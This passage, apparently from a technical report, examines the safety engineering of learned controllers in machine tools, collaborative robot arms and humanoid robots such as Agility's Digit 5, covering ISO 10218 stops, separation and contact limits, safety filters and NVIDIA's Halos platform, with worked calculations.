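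There is little evidence of learned closed-loop control in everyday production. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers or robots on real hardware, so this kind of tuning is well tested. But the machine experiments described here were tuning sessions, and unlike the trial at Yokkaichi, none followed a learned controller through months of production. In the drive experiments, the software adjusted a few numbers in a conventional formula, which then stayed fixed while it ran the machine. No experiment used a neural network to move a machine tool during production.

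Longer tests matter partly because tools wear. The grinding temperature generally rises as the wheel dulls, so a setting that is safe for the first insert may burn the eighth. Old measurements can make the set of safe settings look larger than it is, so the software has to discard them or allow for change over time.

### Exit states

Machines usually shut down when they detect a possible threat. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* notes that this protects workers but can greatly reduce production. In some operations, stopping halfway is also dangerous.

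Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers approve an exit state for autonomous machines to follow when they lose permission to act. The right exit depends on the operation, as these examples show:

| Operation | Effect of stopping at once | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling a deep hole | The drill may jam or break in the hole | Retract |
| Filling a mould | Plastic hardens in a partly filled mould | Finish |
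| Lifting a part with a powered clamp | The part falls if the clamp loses power | Hold |
| Moving an empty table | Little or none | Stop |

A learned controller can lose permission to act without a fault or an immediate hazard. For example, a supervisor might end its session while its current action is safe, which gives the machine time to finish or retract. If someone reaches into the machine, the safety function has to override this exit plan. The EU Machinery Regulation does not allow a learned controller to block a stop command.

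Existing standards and engineering practice may already define suitable exits from an action in progress. PackML has states for holding, stopping and aborting, ISA-88 covers batch processes, and engineers often specify the position a valve takes when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that these exits cover every action the learned controller can start. In a Simplex system, the monitor must therefore track the stage of the cycle as well as the machine's position and speed. For example, a conventional controller needs a measurement of how much plastic is already in a mould before it can finish filling it.

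Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator. If a drill advances at 5 mm/s and the signal takes 0.4 seconds, the drill goes 2 mm deeper before it responds, which is too far if the clamp is 1 mm below the part.

Engineers can test exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the plan. Many random tests are needed to check a short dangerous stage. If the stage lasts 0.2 seconds in a 20-second cycle, each test has a 1% chance of hitting it, and about 300 tests are needed for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Deliberate tests at the stages engineers already consider dangerous would find problems there sooner.

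### Coordinating a factory floor

Checks on single machines may miss problems that arise on a production line. Suppose one machine makes six parts a minute, the next can take only five, and the space between them holds ten. That space fills in ten minutes, and the first machine then has to stop. If that machine is a furnace, the parts inside may overheat, even though each command was acceptable on its own.

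A US project at the University of Notre Dame, with $483,188 in funding from June 2023 to May 2026, studied reinforcement learning for this kind of coordination, covering both the machines and the communication networks that manage the flow of material between them. It aimed to train a controller in a virtual factory and then adapt it during operation, because training alone does not guarantee that the controller will be safe and stable in a real factory.

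*Learning How to Control*, a project poster by Lemmon, Duan and Sobral, describes a plan to represent the virtual factory as a graph and use it to build control barrier functions as the basis for shields on the real floor. A later poster with the same title, by Lemmon, Duan and Rafieisangari, describes a more local method. It estimates how likely the controller is to reach the edge of a small region of states without a failure that forces training to restart, then chooses actions that make such failures less likely. This speeds up learning, but a lower chance of failure is a weaker result than a proof that the controller stays safe.

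The preliminary results come from robotic and flow-control systems, including a hopping robot that must keep its forward speed as the slope changes. They show that a controller can adapt to physical effects missing from its original model. The researchers planned to test coordination on a multi-robot model of a factory floor, and both posters list that experiment as future work.

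## Robot arms working near people

Some robot arms share a workbench with people, so they can't be kept behind a locked door as a milling machine can. Established safety equipment protects these people by measuring where they are and limiting how fast the arm can move and how hard it can press, whether the arm's controller is learned or programmed. It gives much less protection against hazards from the object in the gripper.

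### From camera image to motor

The most general learned controllers for arms are vision-language-action models. These large neural networks receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and output movements. A typical system works in four stages:

1. Cameras record the workspace, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position.
2. The network turns the images, the instruction and the joint positions into a short series of actions. Each action might move and rotate the gripper slightly, and open or close it.
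3. The robot's own controller calculates the joint movements that produce each action.
4. The motor drives supply the current and correct each joint's position many times between one action and the next.

Some networks output joint movements directly, which makes the third stage unnecessary.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests one such model, π0.5, on a simulated arm that receives 20 actions a second. At 1 m/s, a gripper moves 5 cm between actions. If a network plans one second of actions at a time, the last of the 20 relies on images that are 0.95 seconds old. A person walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s comes about 1.5 m closer in that time.

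*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot can apply a harmful force before anyone reviews it, so the check has to happen within the control cycle. A chatbot's operator, by contrast, can screen a harmful answer before it reaches the user.

The safety equipment has its own path to the motors. Laser scanners or light curtains detect people, and joint sensors measure the arm's speed and position. A safety controller, usually with duplicate circuits that check each other, compares these measurements with fixed limits. If a measurement is outside its limit, the safety controller signals the drives to stop or cuts the motors' power. The learned controller must not be able to override either action.

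The limits also need protection. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It reports that the new edition requires an assessment of cyber threats and a checksum for the safety settings, a short code used to detect changes to them.

### Stops under ISO 10218

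Part 1 of ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpieces and nearby machinery. Both parts are for workplaces with adult workers and exclude places open to the public. The current edition dates from February 2025. It absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a specification for people and robots that share a workspace (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

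The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Manufacturers who follow them can presume that they meet the matching requirements of the outgoing Machinery Directive.

The new edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It explains that engineers can verify only a complete application as collaborative. For example, the same arm may be safe when holding a sponge but dangerous when holding a blade. Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 has a separate clause on learned control, so a learned arm has to meet the same requirements as a programmed one.

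The standard requires three stop functions:

- An emergency stop ends all hazardous motion when someone presses a button. Its default performance level is PL c.
- A protective stop acts automatically when a device such as a scanner detects someone. Its default is PL d, a stricter level.
- A normal stop lets an operator end work, for example at the end of a shift, without dropping the load. IBF Solutions adds that it should also discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine purposes.

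An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button, so it can only supplement the protective stop. Designers may choose a level other than the default only after a more thorough risk assessment.

A separate standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | What happens | Main drawback |
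|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes stop the arm | The arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then power goes off | Stopping relies on the drives working |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and power stays on | The arm could move again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits an arm that stops many times a day for passing workers, because the arm can restart quickly. While the arm is stopped, the safety controller has to check that it stays still, a function called monitored standstill. After such a stop, a learned controller needs to discard any remaining actions it planned beforehand, because a worker may have moved something during the stop.

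### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough from people that it can stop before they reach it. The formula for the minimum distance came from ISO/TS 15066. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it is now in a mandatory annex to Part 2. When the person and the arm move straight toward each other at constant speed, and the arm then brakes evenly, it becomes

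S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½v_r T_s + A

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the arm's. The reaction time T_r runs from when the person comes within range until braking starts, and T_s is the time the arm then needs to stop. The allowance A covers errors in measuring the person's and the arm's positions, and how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds and the allowance is 0.2 m.

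| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Allowance | | 0.20 m |
| Minimum separation | | 1.09 m |

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far from a hazard to place safety sensors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's two speeds as 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s, the distance in the example rises to 1.25 m. Under the standard, the reaching allowance for a light curtain is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. When d is 40, the allowance is 208 mm, close to the 0.2 m in the example.

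T_r does not include the learned controller's computing time, because the stop signal bypasses the controller. But the controller can lengthen T_s by extending the arm or picking up something heavy. If T_s rises to 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance becomes 1.51 m. Engineers can time a programmed arm's stops along its known path, but a learned arm has no fixed path, so they have to assume its slowest possible stop or use a safety function that limits the stopping time.

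Many installations slow the arm before they stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a larger warning field around it. The arm runs at full speed when nobody is in either field. Its speed falls linearly as a person moves from the outer boundary to the inner one, and it stops when someone enters the protective field. With boundaries at 1.1 m and 2.1 m, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 m away. The study tracks where people stand over time and uses the results to propose better boundaries, because a field that covers a busy walkway slows the arm whenever someone passes.

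### Limits on contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. The standard distinguishes clamping, where the arm traps a body part (such as a hand against a table), from brief contact, where the body part can move away (such as a shoulder the arm brushes).

Each kind of contact has limits for 29 regions of the body. IBF Solutions explains that force limits usually matter most for broad surfaces, such as the robot arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges. The table of limits is guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 now requires companies to measure the forces and pressures in each application. It also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face or head.

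A simple model converts a force limit into a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists its inputs as the maximum force F, the stiffness k of the body part, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part, m_r and m_h. The model treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. At the highest permitted speed,

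½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

with μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h).

As an example, suppose the arm has an effective mass of 15 kg and the body part 5 kg, with a stiffness of 30,000 N/m and a force limit of 150 N. Then μ is 3.75 kg and the speed limit is about 0.45 m/s. If the body part is against a table and can't move away, it behaves as if its mass were very large. That raises μ to 15 kg and halves the speed limit to 0.22 m/s with the same force limit.

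A slow arm can also keep pushing after it touches someone, so engineers have to limit the motors' sustained force. An arm that stops and holds its position can keep a person's hand trapped, which is why both parts of the standard have clauses on moving the arm without motor power.

The 2025 edition creates a category with lighter requirements for weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s, and most of its safety functions need only PL b. All other robots are Class II and usually need PL d, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many fast applications, because contact limits would slow the arm too much.

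### Safety filters on real and simulated arms

An arm that slows for every approaching person may do little work. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues measured this loss of work and tried to reduce it with a safety filter. They used simulations and a real UR10e, an arm common in factories.

The comparison method assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s. With this method, the arm completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds (about four hours) of simulated pick-and-place work and averaged 15% of its normal speed. The filter instead used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the arm braked, and kept that gap above 0.25 m. With the filter, the arm completed 994 laps, but it swerved so far from its path that it could have hit fixed equipment. A second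 version, which could slow the arm and had to keep it near the path, cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm.

Much of the extra output comes from replacing a cautious assumption with a measurement. With the study's settings, an arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.55 seconds to react and stop. A person lunging from a standstill at 3 m/s² would cover 0.45 m in that time, more than the 0.25 m margin. The filter therefore needs a reliable sensor and a margin for sudden movements. The simulated person followed recorded movements and could not react to the arm. The controller behind the filter was conventional.

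Tests with vision-language-action models mostly involve objects rather than people. *Your Model Already Knows* uses SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to manipulation tasks. It measures the share of runs that complete the task, the share with a collision, and the share that complete the task without a collision. The last is the most useful, because a filter could prevent every collision by keeping the arm still, but the arm would then never complete the task.

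The number of tasks completed without a collision can rise even when the total number completed falls. For example, if a model completes 60 of 100 tasks but hits something in 40 of those 60, it has 20 safe successes. If a filter reduces completed tasks to 50 but only 10 of those involve a collision, safe successes double to 40.

*VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm, including the elbow and forearm. In one group of tasks, the filter reduced overall success but nearly doubled safe success. Across all the groups combined, it raised both, perhaps because a collision often ruins the task.

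The filter did not prevent every collision. The simulator surrounds objects with simplified shapes and records a collision whenever the arm touches one. The arm really overlapped an object in 89% of recorded collisions without the filter and 41% with it. These percentages do not measure the chance of a real collision in a task. A complete whole-body filter should in principle allow no real collisions. The study attributes some of the remaining overlap to the simulator, in which touching a simplified shape can push the arm off course and into the object. It relies on hardware runs to show that the filter is practical around moving obstacles.

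A filter also has to let the arm touch the object it is meant to pick up. *Your Model Already Knows* identifies that object from the model's attention, internal values that show which parts of the image most influence its output. This adds little computation and works while obstacles move. But because the filter relies on the model's attention, both can make the same mistake. If the model attends to a person's hand instead of a cup, the filter could treat the hand as the object to grasp.

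Shared cameras create a similar problem. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a knock shifts a robot's camera, so an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is. A collision monitor that uses the same camera accepts the unsafe path.

Hardware trials would have to be very large to establish a low failure rate. By the calculation in the section on certification, 300 runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate per run. Runs in one session share the same lighting, calibration and object positions, so their results may be correlated. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* calculates that 300 runs in 15 sessions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each session, provide about as much evidence as 103 independent runs. The bound then rises to about 3%.

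A filter with this level of evidence cannot replace a PL d protective stop, but it can reduce how often the stop triggers.

### Learned arms in commercial use

Warehouses are a leading commercial setting for robot arms that use machine learning. Amazon's Sparrow, introduced in 2022, picks assorted products from containers, as do arms that run software from Covariant, whose founders joined Amazon in 2024. Neural networks help these arms recognise products and choose how to grasp them.

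Picking arms typically work in guarded cells. Conveyors bring goods in and out, a fence keeps people away, and opening the gate stops the arm. This protection does not depend on predicting what the learned controller will do. People rarely need to go inside, and when they do, it is mostly to clear jams or make repairs. A well-known early accident happened in similar circumstances.

### Old injuries and new hazards

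Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes three accidents with programmed machines:

- In 1979, a fault in the inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan meant that Robert Williams had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed into a storage rack where the robots were still running, and one crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body.
- In 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence at a Japanese plant to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have cut its power. He accidentally started the robot, which crushed him, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it.
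- In 1984, a worker in the United States crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot crushed him, apparently in a spot that he had considered safe. He had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

In each accident, someone was within reach of a machine that could still move. This hazard existed before learned controllers, and the remedies are the same for learned and conventional controllers. A scanner inside the fence could have stopped the robot in each case. A restart interlock, which keeps a stopped machine from starting again until someone deliberately resets it, helps protect people during repairs.

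Learned controllers can make this old hazard worse. Workers can get used to the path of a programmed arm, but a learned controller may move the arm along a different route each time. The arm may also pause because its computer is slow, and a worker could mistake the pause for the end of the task.

Other hazards come from the flexibility that makes learned arms useful. A programmed arm handles the parts its engineers planned for, whereas an arm that follows spoken or written instructions can pick up the wrong object or carry the right one dangerously. The three accidents provide no evidence about how often this happens.

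### Knives and hot drinks

A protective stop responds to distance, speed and force, but not to what the arm is holding, so even a Class I robot can be dangerous with a knife. If it presses with its maximum force of 50 N through a pad of 10 cm², the pressure is 5 N/cm². Through a blade edge 20 mm long and 0.1 mm thick, the same force produces 2,500 N/cm², 500 times as much.

The knife also extends the arm's reach. If it projects 20 cm beyond the gripper and the safety controller measures only to the gripper, the true separation may be 20 cm less than the controller calculates. In the earlier example, that would use up the entire allowance.

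When an arm is carrying a hot drink, stopping can itself cause the injury. An arm that brakes from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds slows at 3.3 m/s², about a third of gravitational acceleration. This tilts the liquid's surface by about 19°. In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises about 1.4 cm at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. A nearly full cup would spill toward the person who triggered the stop. A gentler stop would avoid this but need a larger separation distance, because the arm takes longer to stop.

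Engineers conventionally assess the hazards of a workpiece before work begins, because it is part of the application. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) contrasts a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues. The standard does not cover loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal or acid. Advance assessment works for a machine that handles ten known parts but is difficult to apply to an arm that may pick up anything on a kitchen counter.

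### Checks on the meaning of an action

Some researchers want safety filters to follow rules that depend on what objects are and what people want. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter that takes its constraint in words, such as which object to avoid or which block to move first. A learned model estimates whether a safe action will remain available, and a learned backup controller takes over if the estimate falls too low.

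The results show that turning a rule into a safe movement is difficult. When two forbidden obstacles stood close together, the backup controller sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. In a block-stacking task, the filter usually enforced the required order, but the arm completed the stack much less often. Most failures occurred because the filter moved the gripper to where it could no longer grasp the block. When blocks were close together, the filter also identified the one nearest to the robot less accurately, so it enforced the order less reliably.

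In the stacking task, the main controller was a fixed program that could not recover from an awkward gripper position, though a learned controller might cope better. The rules were also simpler than those needed around people. The order of blocks is easy to define, but rules for handling a knife are harder to write because it may be safe on a chopping board, dangerous near a hand, and safe again if the arm offers it handle first.

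*VLPSA* gives another example of a mistake about meaning. In some failed runs, the model tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. The filter could not correct the misunderstanding, so the task failed. It would be worse if the filter wrongly classified a dangerous object as permitted, because its distance calculation would not correct that error.

A check on meaning would have to be extremely reliable to serve as a safety function. If an arm picks up a dangerous object near a person ten times an hour and the check misses 1% of them, it fails 0.1 times an hour, which is 100,000 times the PL d ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the check could miss at most one dangerous object in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million realistic trials without a miss.

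Engineers can avoid much of this problem by restricting what the arm can pick up, for example by keeping knives in a locked drawer, using cups with lids and fitting a gripper that cannot hold thin blades. They can then set the speed, force and pressure limits for the most dangerous object still within reach. The arm can do fewer tasks, but its safety no longer depends on a network recognising every object correctly.

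## Mobile and humanoid robots

Most robot arms are bolted in place, so a protective stop can hold them still or cut their power. The safe way to stop a mobile robot depends on how it stays upright. A robot on three or more wheels can brake and cut its motors. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance and falls if it loses power, so its backup system has to keep controlling it until it reaches a position it can hold without power, such as sitting.

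Wheeled robots have a limit too, because hard braking can tip a tall one forward. The back wheels stay on the floor as long as

deceleration ≤ g × d/h

where g is gravitational acceleration, h is the height of the centre of mass and d is its distance behind the front wheels. If h is 1 m and d is 0.3 m, the limit is 2.9 m/s², and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can stop in about 0.4 m. Engineers can measure this distance with the tallest and heaviest load and build it into the safety settings. A walking robot has no such fixed stopping distance.

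### Falling and recovering

*Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the safety supplier FORT Robotics, warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid's motors can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is therefore unsuitable in most positions. A category 1 stop, which uses the motors to bring the robot to rest before cutting power, works only if there is enough time for the robot to come to rest.

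A simple model shows how little time there is. It treats the robot as a single mass moving at a constant height h above the foot it is standing on. The mass is a horizontal distance x from the foot and moves away from it at speed v. Engineers combine the two into one number:

s = x + v√(h/g)

This is how far from the standing foot the robot would have to put its other foot to come to rest. Gravity accelerates the mass away from the foot at gx/h, so while the robot stays on the same foot, s grows exponentially:

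s(t) = s(0) × e^(t/√(h/g))

With h at 1 m, √(h/g) is 0.32 seconds. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to swing a foot forward and can step at most 0.6 m. During each swing, s grows by a factor of 2.56, and the step then reduces it by up to 0.6 m. The robot can recover if s starts below 0.6/(2.56 − 1) = 0.38 m. The table compares a prompt backup with one that reacts 0.1 seconds late, both starting with s at 0.35 m.

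| | s with a prompt backup | s with a late backup |
|---|---|---|
| When the backup takes over | 0.35 m | 0.48 m |
| After one step | 0.30 m | 0.63 m |
| After two steps | 0.16 m | 1.00 m |
| After three steps | 0 | falling |

The prompt backup needs 1.6 m of floor to stop the robot, which steps in the direction it was falling. That may be toward the person it is stopping for. A separation distance calculated as it is for a robot arm would have to include these steps, plus the robot's height in case it falls anyway. The backup controller also has to be a walking controller, which is much harder to prove safe than one that closes a valve.

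A falling humanoid robot releases far more energy than the contact that safety standards allow. Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 1,100 joules. The example of permitted contact in the section on robot arms involved less than 0.4 joules. A person would absorb only part of the energy of a fall, but even 1% of it would be about 30 times the energy in that example.

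Larger humanoids are more dangerous when they fall. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that a full-sized humanoid falls with eight times the energy of a half-sized one. If the proportions stay the same, the full-sized robot has eight times the mass and also falls from twice the height, so the energy is actually 16 times as great. Brooks recalls being "way too close" to a Digit when it fell several years ago, and he has not gone near a walking one since.

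Ackerman describes an experiment in which Japanese researchers let the humanoid HRP-2Kai fall with an airbag fitted to soften the impact. The robot was not severely damaged, apart from a problem with its neck. The airbag protected the robot, but a person underneath would still have borne its weight.

### How a robot learns to walk

Developers usually train a learned walking controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because a real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn. For walking, the training typically works as follows:

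1. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, on floors with different slopes and friction.
2. Many times a second, the network receives the joint positions, the tilt and rotation of the body, and the requested walking speed.
3. It outputs a target position for each joint, and the motor drives move the joints toward those targets.
4. The reward gives points for matching the requested speed and staying upright, and deducts points for jerky movement and wasted energy. A fall ends the run.

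The designers also vary the robot's mass, motor strength and sensor delay from copy to copy. A network that handles all these versions is more likely to handle the real robot, which differs from every one of them.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Agility trains its models in tens of thousands of parallel scenarios and combines them with conventional control and recorded demonstrations by remote operators. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility used NVIDIA simulators for this work.

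The walking network often receives its instructions from a slower program. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller that moved from simulation to a real humanoid without further training. It accepts several kinds of instruction, including a walking speed from a joystick, positions for the head and hands, and angles for every joint. A vision-language-action model can therefore determine what the robot does while HOVER sends rapid commands to the motors.

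### What goes wrong on real floors

The network is trained only on the conditions its designers simulated. Suppose the simulated floors had friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0. A foot that lands 0.3 m ahead of a centre of mass 1 m high needs a coefficient of about 0.3 to avoid slipping, so normal steps do not slip on any training floor. On an oily patch with a coefficient of 0.2, the same step slips, and the network has not been trained to respond. Long recovery steps need more grip than ordinary ones, so a slippery floor also shrinks the recoverable set.

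A shifting load can unbalance a humanoid robot. If Digit 5 holds a 22.7 kg load, its maximum, 0.4 m in front of its own centre of mass, it has to lean back about 6 cm to keep the combined weight over its feet. If the load slips out of its grip, the robot is suddenly about 6 cm off balance. In the model above, this offset grows to 15 cm in 0.3 seconds. A stop that cuts power to the arms could have the same effect if it makes them drop the load.

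Factories add problems that are hard to simulate accurately. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists reflections and dust, which can disrupt a robot's perception, and continuous operation, which heats and wears its parts. A hot motor that delivers less torque than the simulated one may be strong enough for normal walking but too weak for a fast recovery step. The weakness would then go unnoticed until the robot needed that step to stay upright.

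### Digit's safety systems

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics is unusually open about the earlier weaknesses of its robot Digit. The third generation's only certified-style safety function was a remote emergency stop, so protection depended on a person noticing the danger and pressing the button.

Agility then added a safety controller outside its robot Digit. This introduced a new cause of falls, because Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller. Most machines stop when they lose a connection, which is usually the right response for an arm or a wheeled robot.

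The next version of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had an onboard safety controller, a programmable logic controller separate from the main control system. Agility also added a handheld stop control and a category 1 stop, which works even if the robot loses its connection. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

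A category 1 stop is difficult to design for this kind of robot. If a timer cuts the power after two seconds, a robot that is still recovering its balance will fall. Without a timer, a faulty controller could keep the robot moving after someone has pressed the stop button. Agility does not explain which program balances Digit during the stop. If it is the main walking controller, the stop fails when that controller caused the emergency.

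Even with this equipment, Agility kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers. On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced Digit 5, which the company designed to work without barriers. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them, not that people can safely touch it while it works.

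Digit 5 uses sensors and neural networks to detect people, and can then steer away, stop or sit down. It gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. An independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a connection to the cloud. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says the robot should also switch off parts of itself near a person, for example by stopping its arms while its legs continue to balance.

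Sitting is the most useful of these responses because a seated robot needs no power to stay up, but sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s would come 3.2 m closer before the robot was seated. Someone who stepped out from behind a shelf 2 m away could reach the robot before then, so it would have to be safe while still standing.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that FORT Robotics will supply a stop pendant for supervisors and a system that gives the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The earlier falls show why Digit 5 must also be able to stop safely when it loses contact with this equipment.

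### Company statements and outside evidence

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours. Its customers include the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. GXO reports that Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at its site in Flowery Branch, Georgia. These deployments are good evidence that the robot can do useful work for long periods.

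These hours are much weaker evidence that the robot is safe near people. Even without a dangerous failure, 65,000 hours would support only PL a (see the section on certification), and Agility's total was reported without a count of falls or emergency stops. The barriers also kept people out of reach, so the hours did not test whether a robot would respond to someone in its path.

Digit 5 weighs about twice as much as Digit 4, which Contrary Research lists at 140 pounds (64 kg), so a fall releases about twice as much energy. It also has redesigned legs and carries heavier loads. Engineers would therefore have to show that any safety evidence from Digit 4 still applies.

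Agility's statements about its progress are inconsistent. Johnson told McKinsey that the company had solved cooperative safety. In July 2026, she called safety around people the industry's biggest challenge and said that all humanoids still had to work inside a work cell, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development goal for Digit 5.

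The release date has also slipped. In March 2025, Agility was preparing to introduce the fifth generation of Digit by the end of that year, according to Contrary Research. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* later gave December 2026 as the date for the first deliveries. Agility now plans early customer access in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year.

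Little outside testing is available to check the company's statements. The robot directory Deploid lists a November 2025 headline about an "OSHA-Recognized Safety Approval" (OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator). Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker* says Agility reported passing a field inspection at a working site. An inspection in 2025 would have covered an earlier Digit, so it would be weak evidence that Digit 5 can detect and avoid people. A Bloomberg article in Claims Journal cautions that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

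### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Digit 5 runs its person detection on hardware from Halos for Robotics, a combination of computers, software and inspection services that NVIDIA adapted from its safety work on self-driving cars. The computer, IGX Thor, has powerful main processors for neural networks and a separate "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock, inputs and outputs. The main processors and the island share a module, and the section on how backup systems fail considers the risks of such sharing.

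NVIDIA has published a design that uses this computer with cameras mounted around a building. It has four parts:

1. Perception software on the main processors tracks people and vehicles, and reports events such as a person entering a loading area.
2. A monitor checks the camera feeds for blocked views, lost connections and conditions unlike the training data, such as dimmed lights.
3. An integrator combines reports from several cameras and discards those that are out of date or below a confidence threshold.
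4. A decision program on the safety island tells the robot to stop, change speed, or switch its own safety functions off or on.

The decision program is a state machine, with a fixed list of conditions and responses that an assessor can check line by line. If the monitor detects a problem with the images, the program turns the robot's own safety functions back on. This follows the Simplex pattern, in which conventional logic decides when to rely on a learned component.

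One example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its own sensors can detect the trailer walls as obstacles and slow it to a crawl. When cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the decision program switches off the forklift's own safety system so that it can work at full speed. The program switches the system back on when a worker steps into the loading area. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has reviewed the safety concept.

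The cameras add protection if they can only stop the robot, but if they can also switch off its sensors, a person the cameras miss may be protected by neither. A high confidence threshold avoids false alarms but makes such misses more likely, because it also discards faint images that might be workers. The threshold for a safety function should therefore usually be low enough that the system treats a possible person as a person.

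NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable". This means that engineers can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if every other part is good enough. It does not give the cameras, the neural network or the robot a SIL. The dangerous failure rates of the parts approximately add up:

total ≈ detection + safety island + stopping mechanism

Suppose the safety island fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is within SIL 3, and that people approach the robot ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 100,000. The network then misses a person 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 100 times the PL d ceiling, and a more reliable safety island would barely reduce the overall failure rate.

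Taking more images reduces the risk of missing a person less than it seems to, because the network can make the same error in every image. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images, and the robot fails to stop only if the network misses the same person in five images in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if in one approach in 10,000 the person is crouching behind a box and the network misses them in every image, the probability is at least one in 10,000. Engineers therefore need to test with many different people, postures and lighting conditions, and preferably add a second sensor that works on another principle, such as a laser scanner.

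NVIDIA's inspection laboratory checks whether customers have integrated its Halos platform correctly. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells Halos, so the laboratory's certificate does not complete certification. Agility is using the laboratory to prepare Digit for final certification by a third party.

### ISO 25785-1

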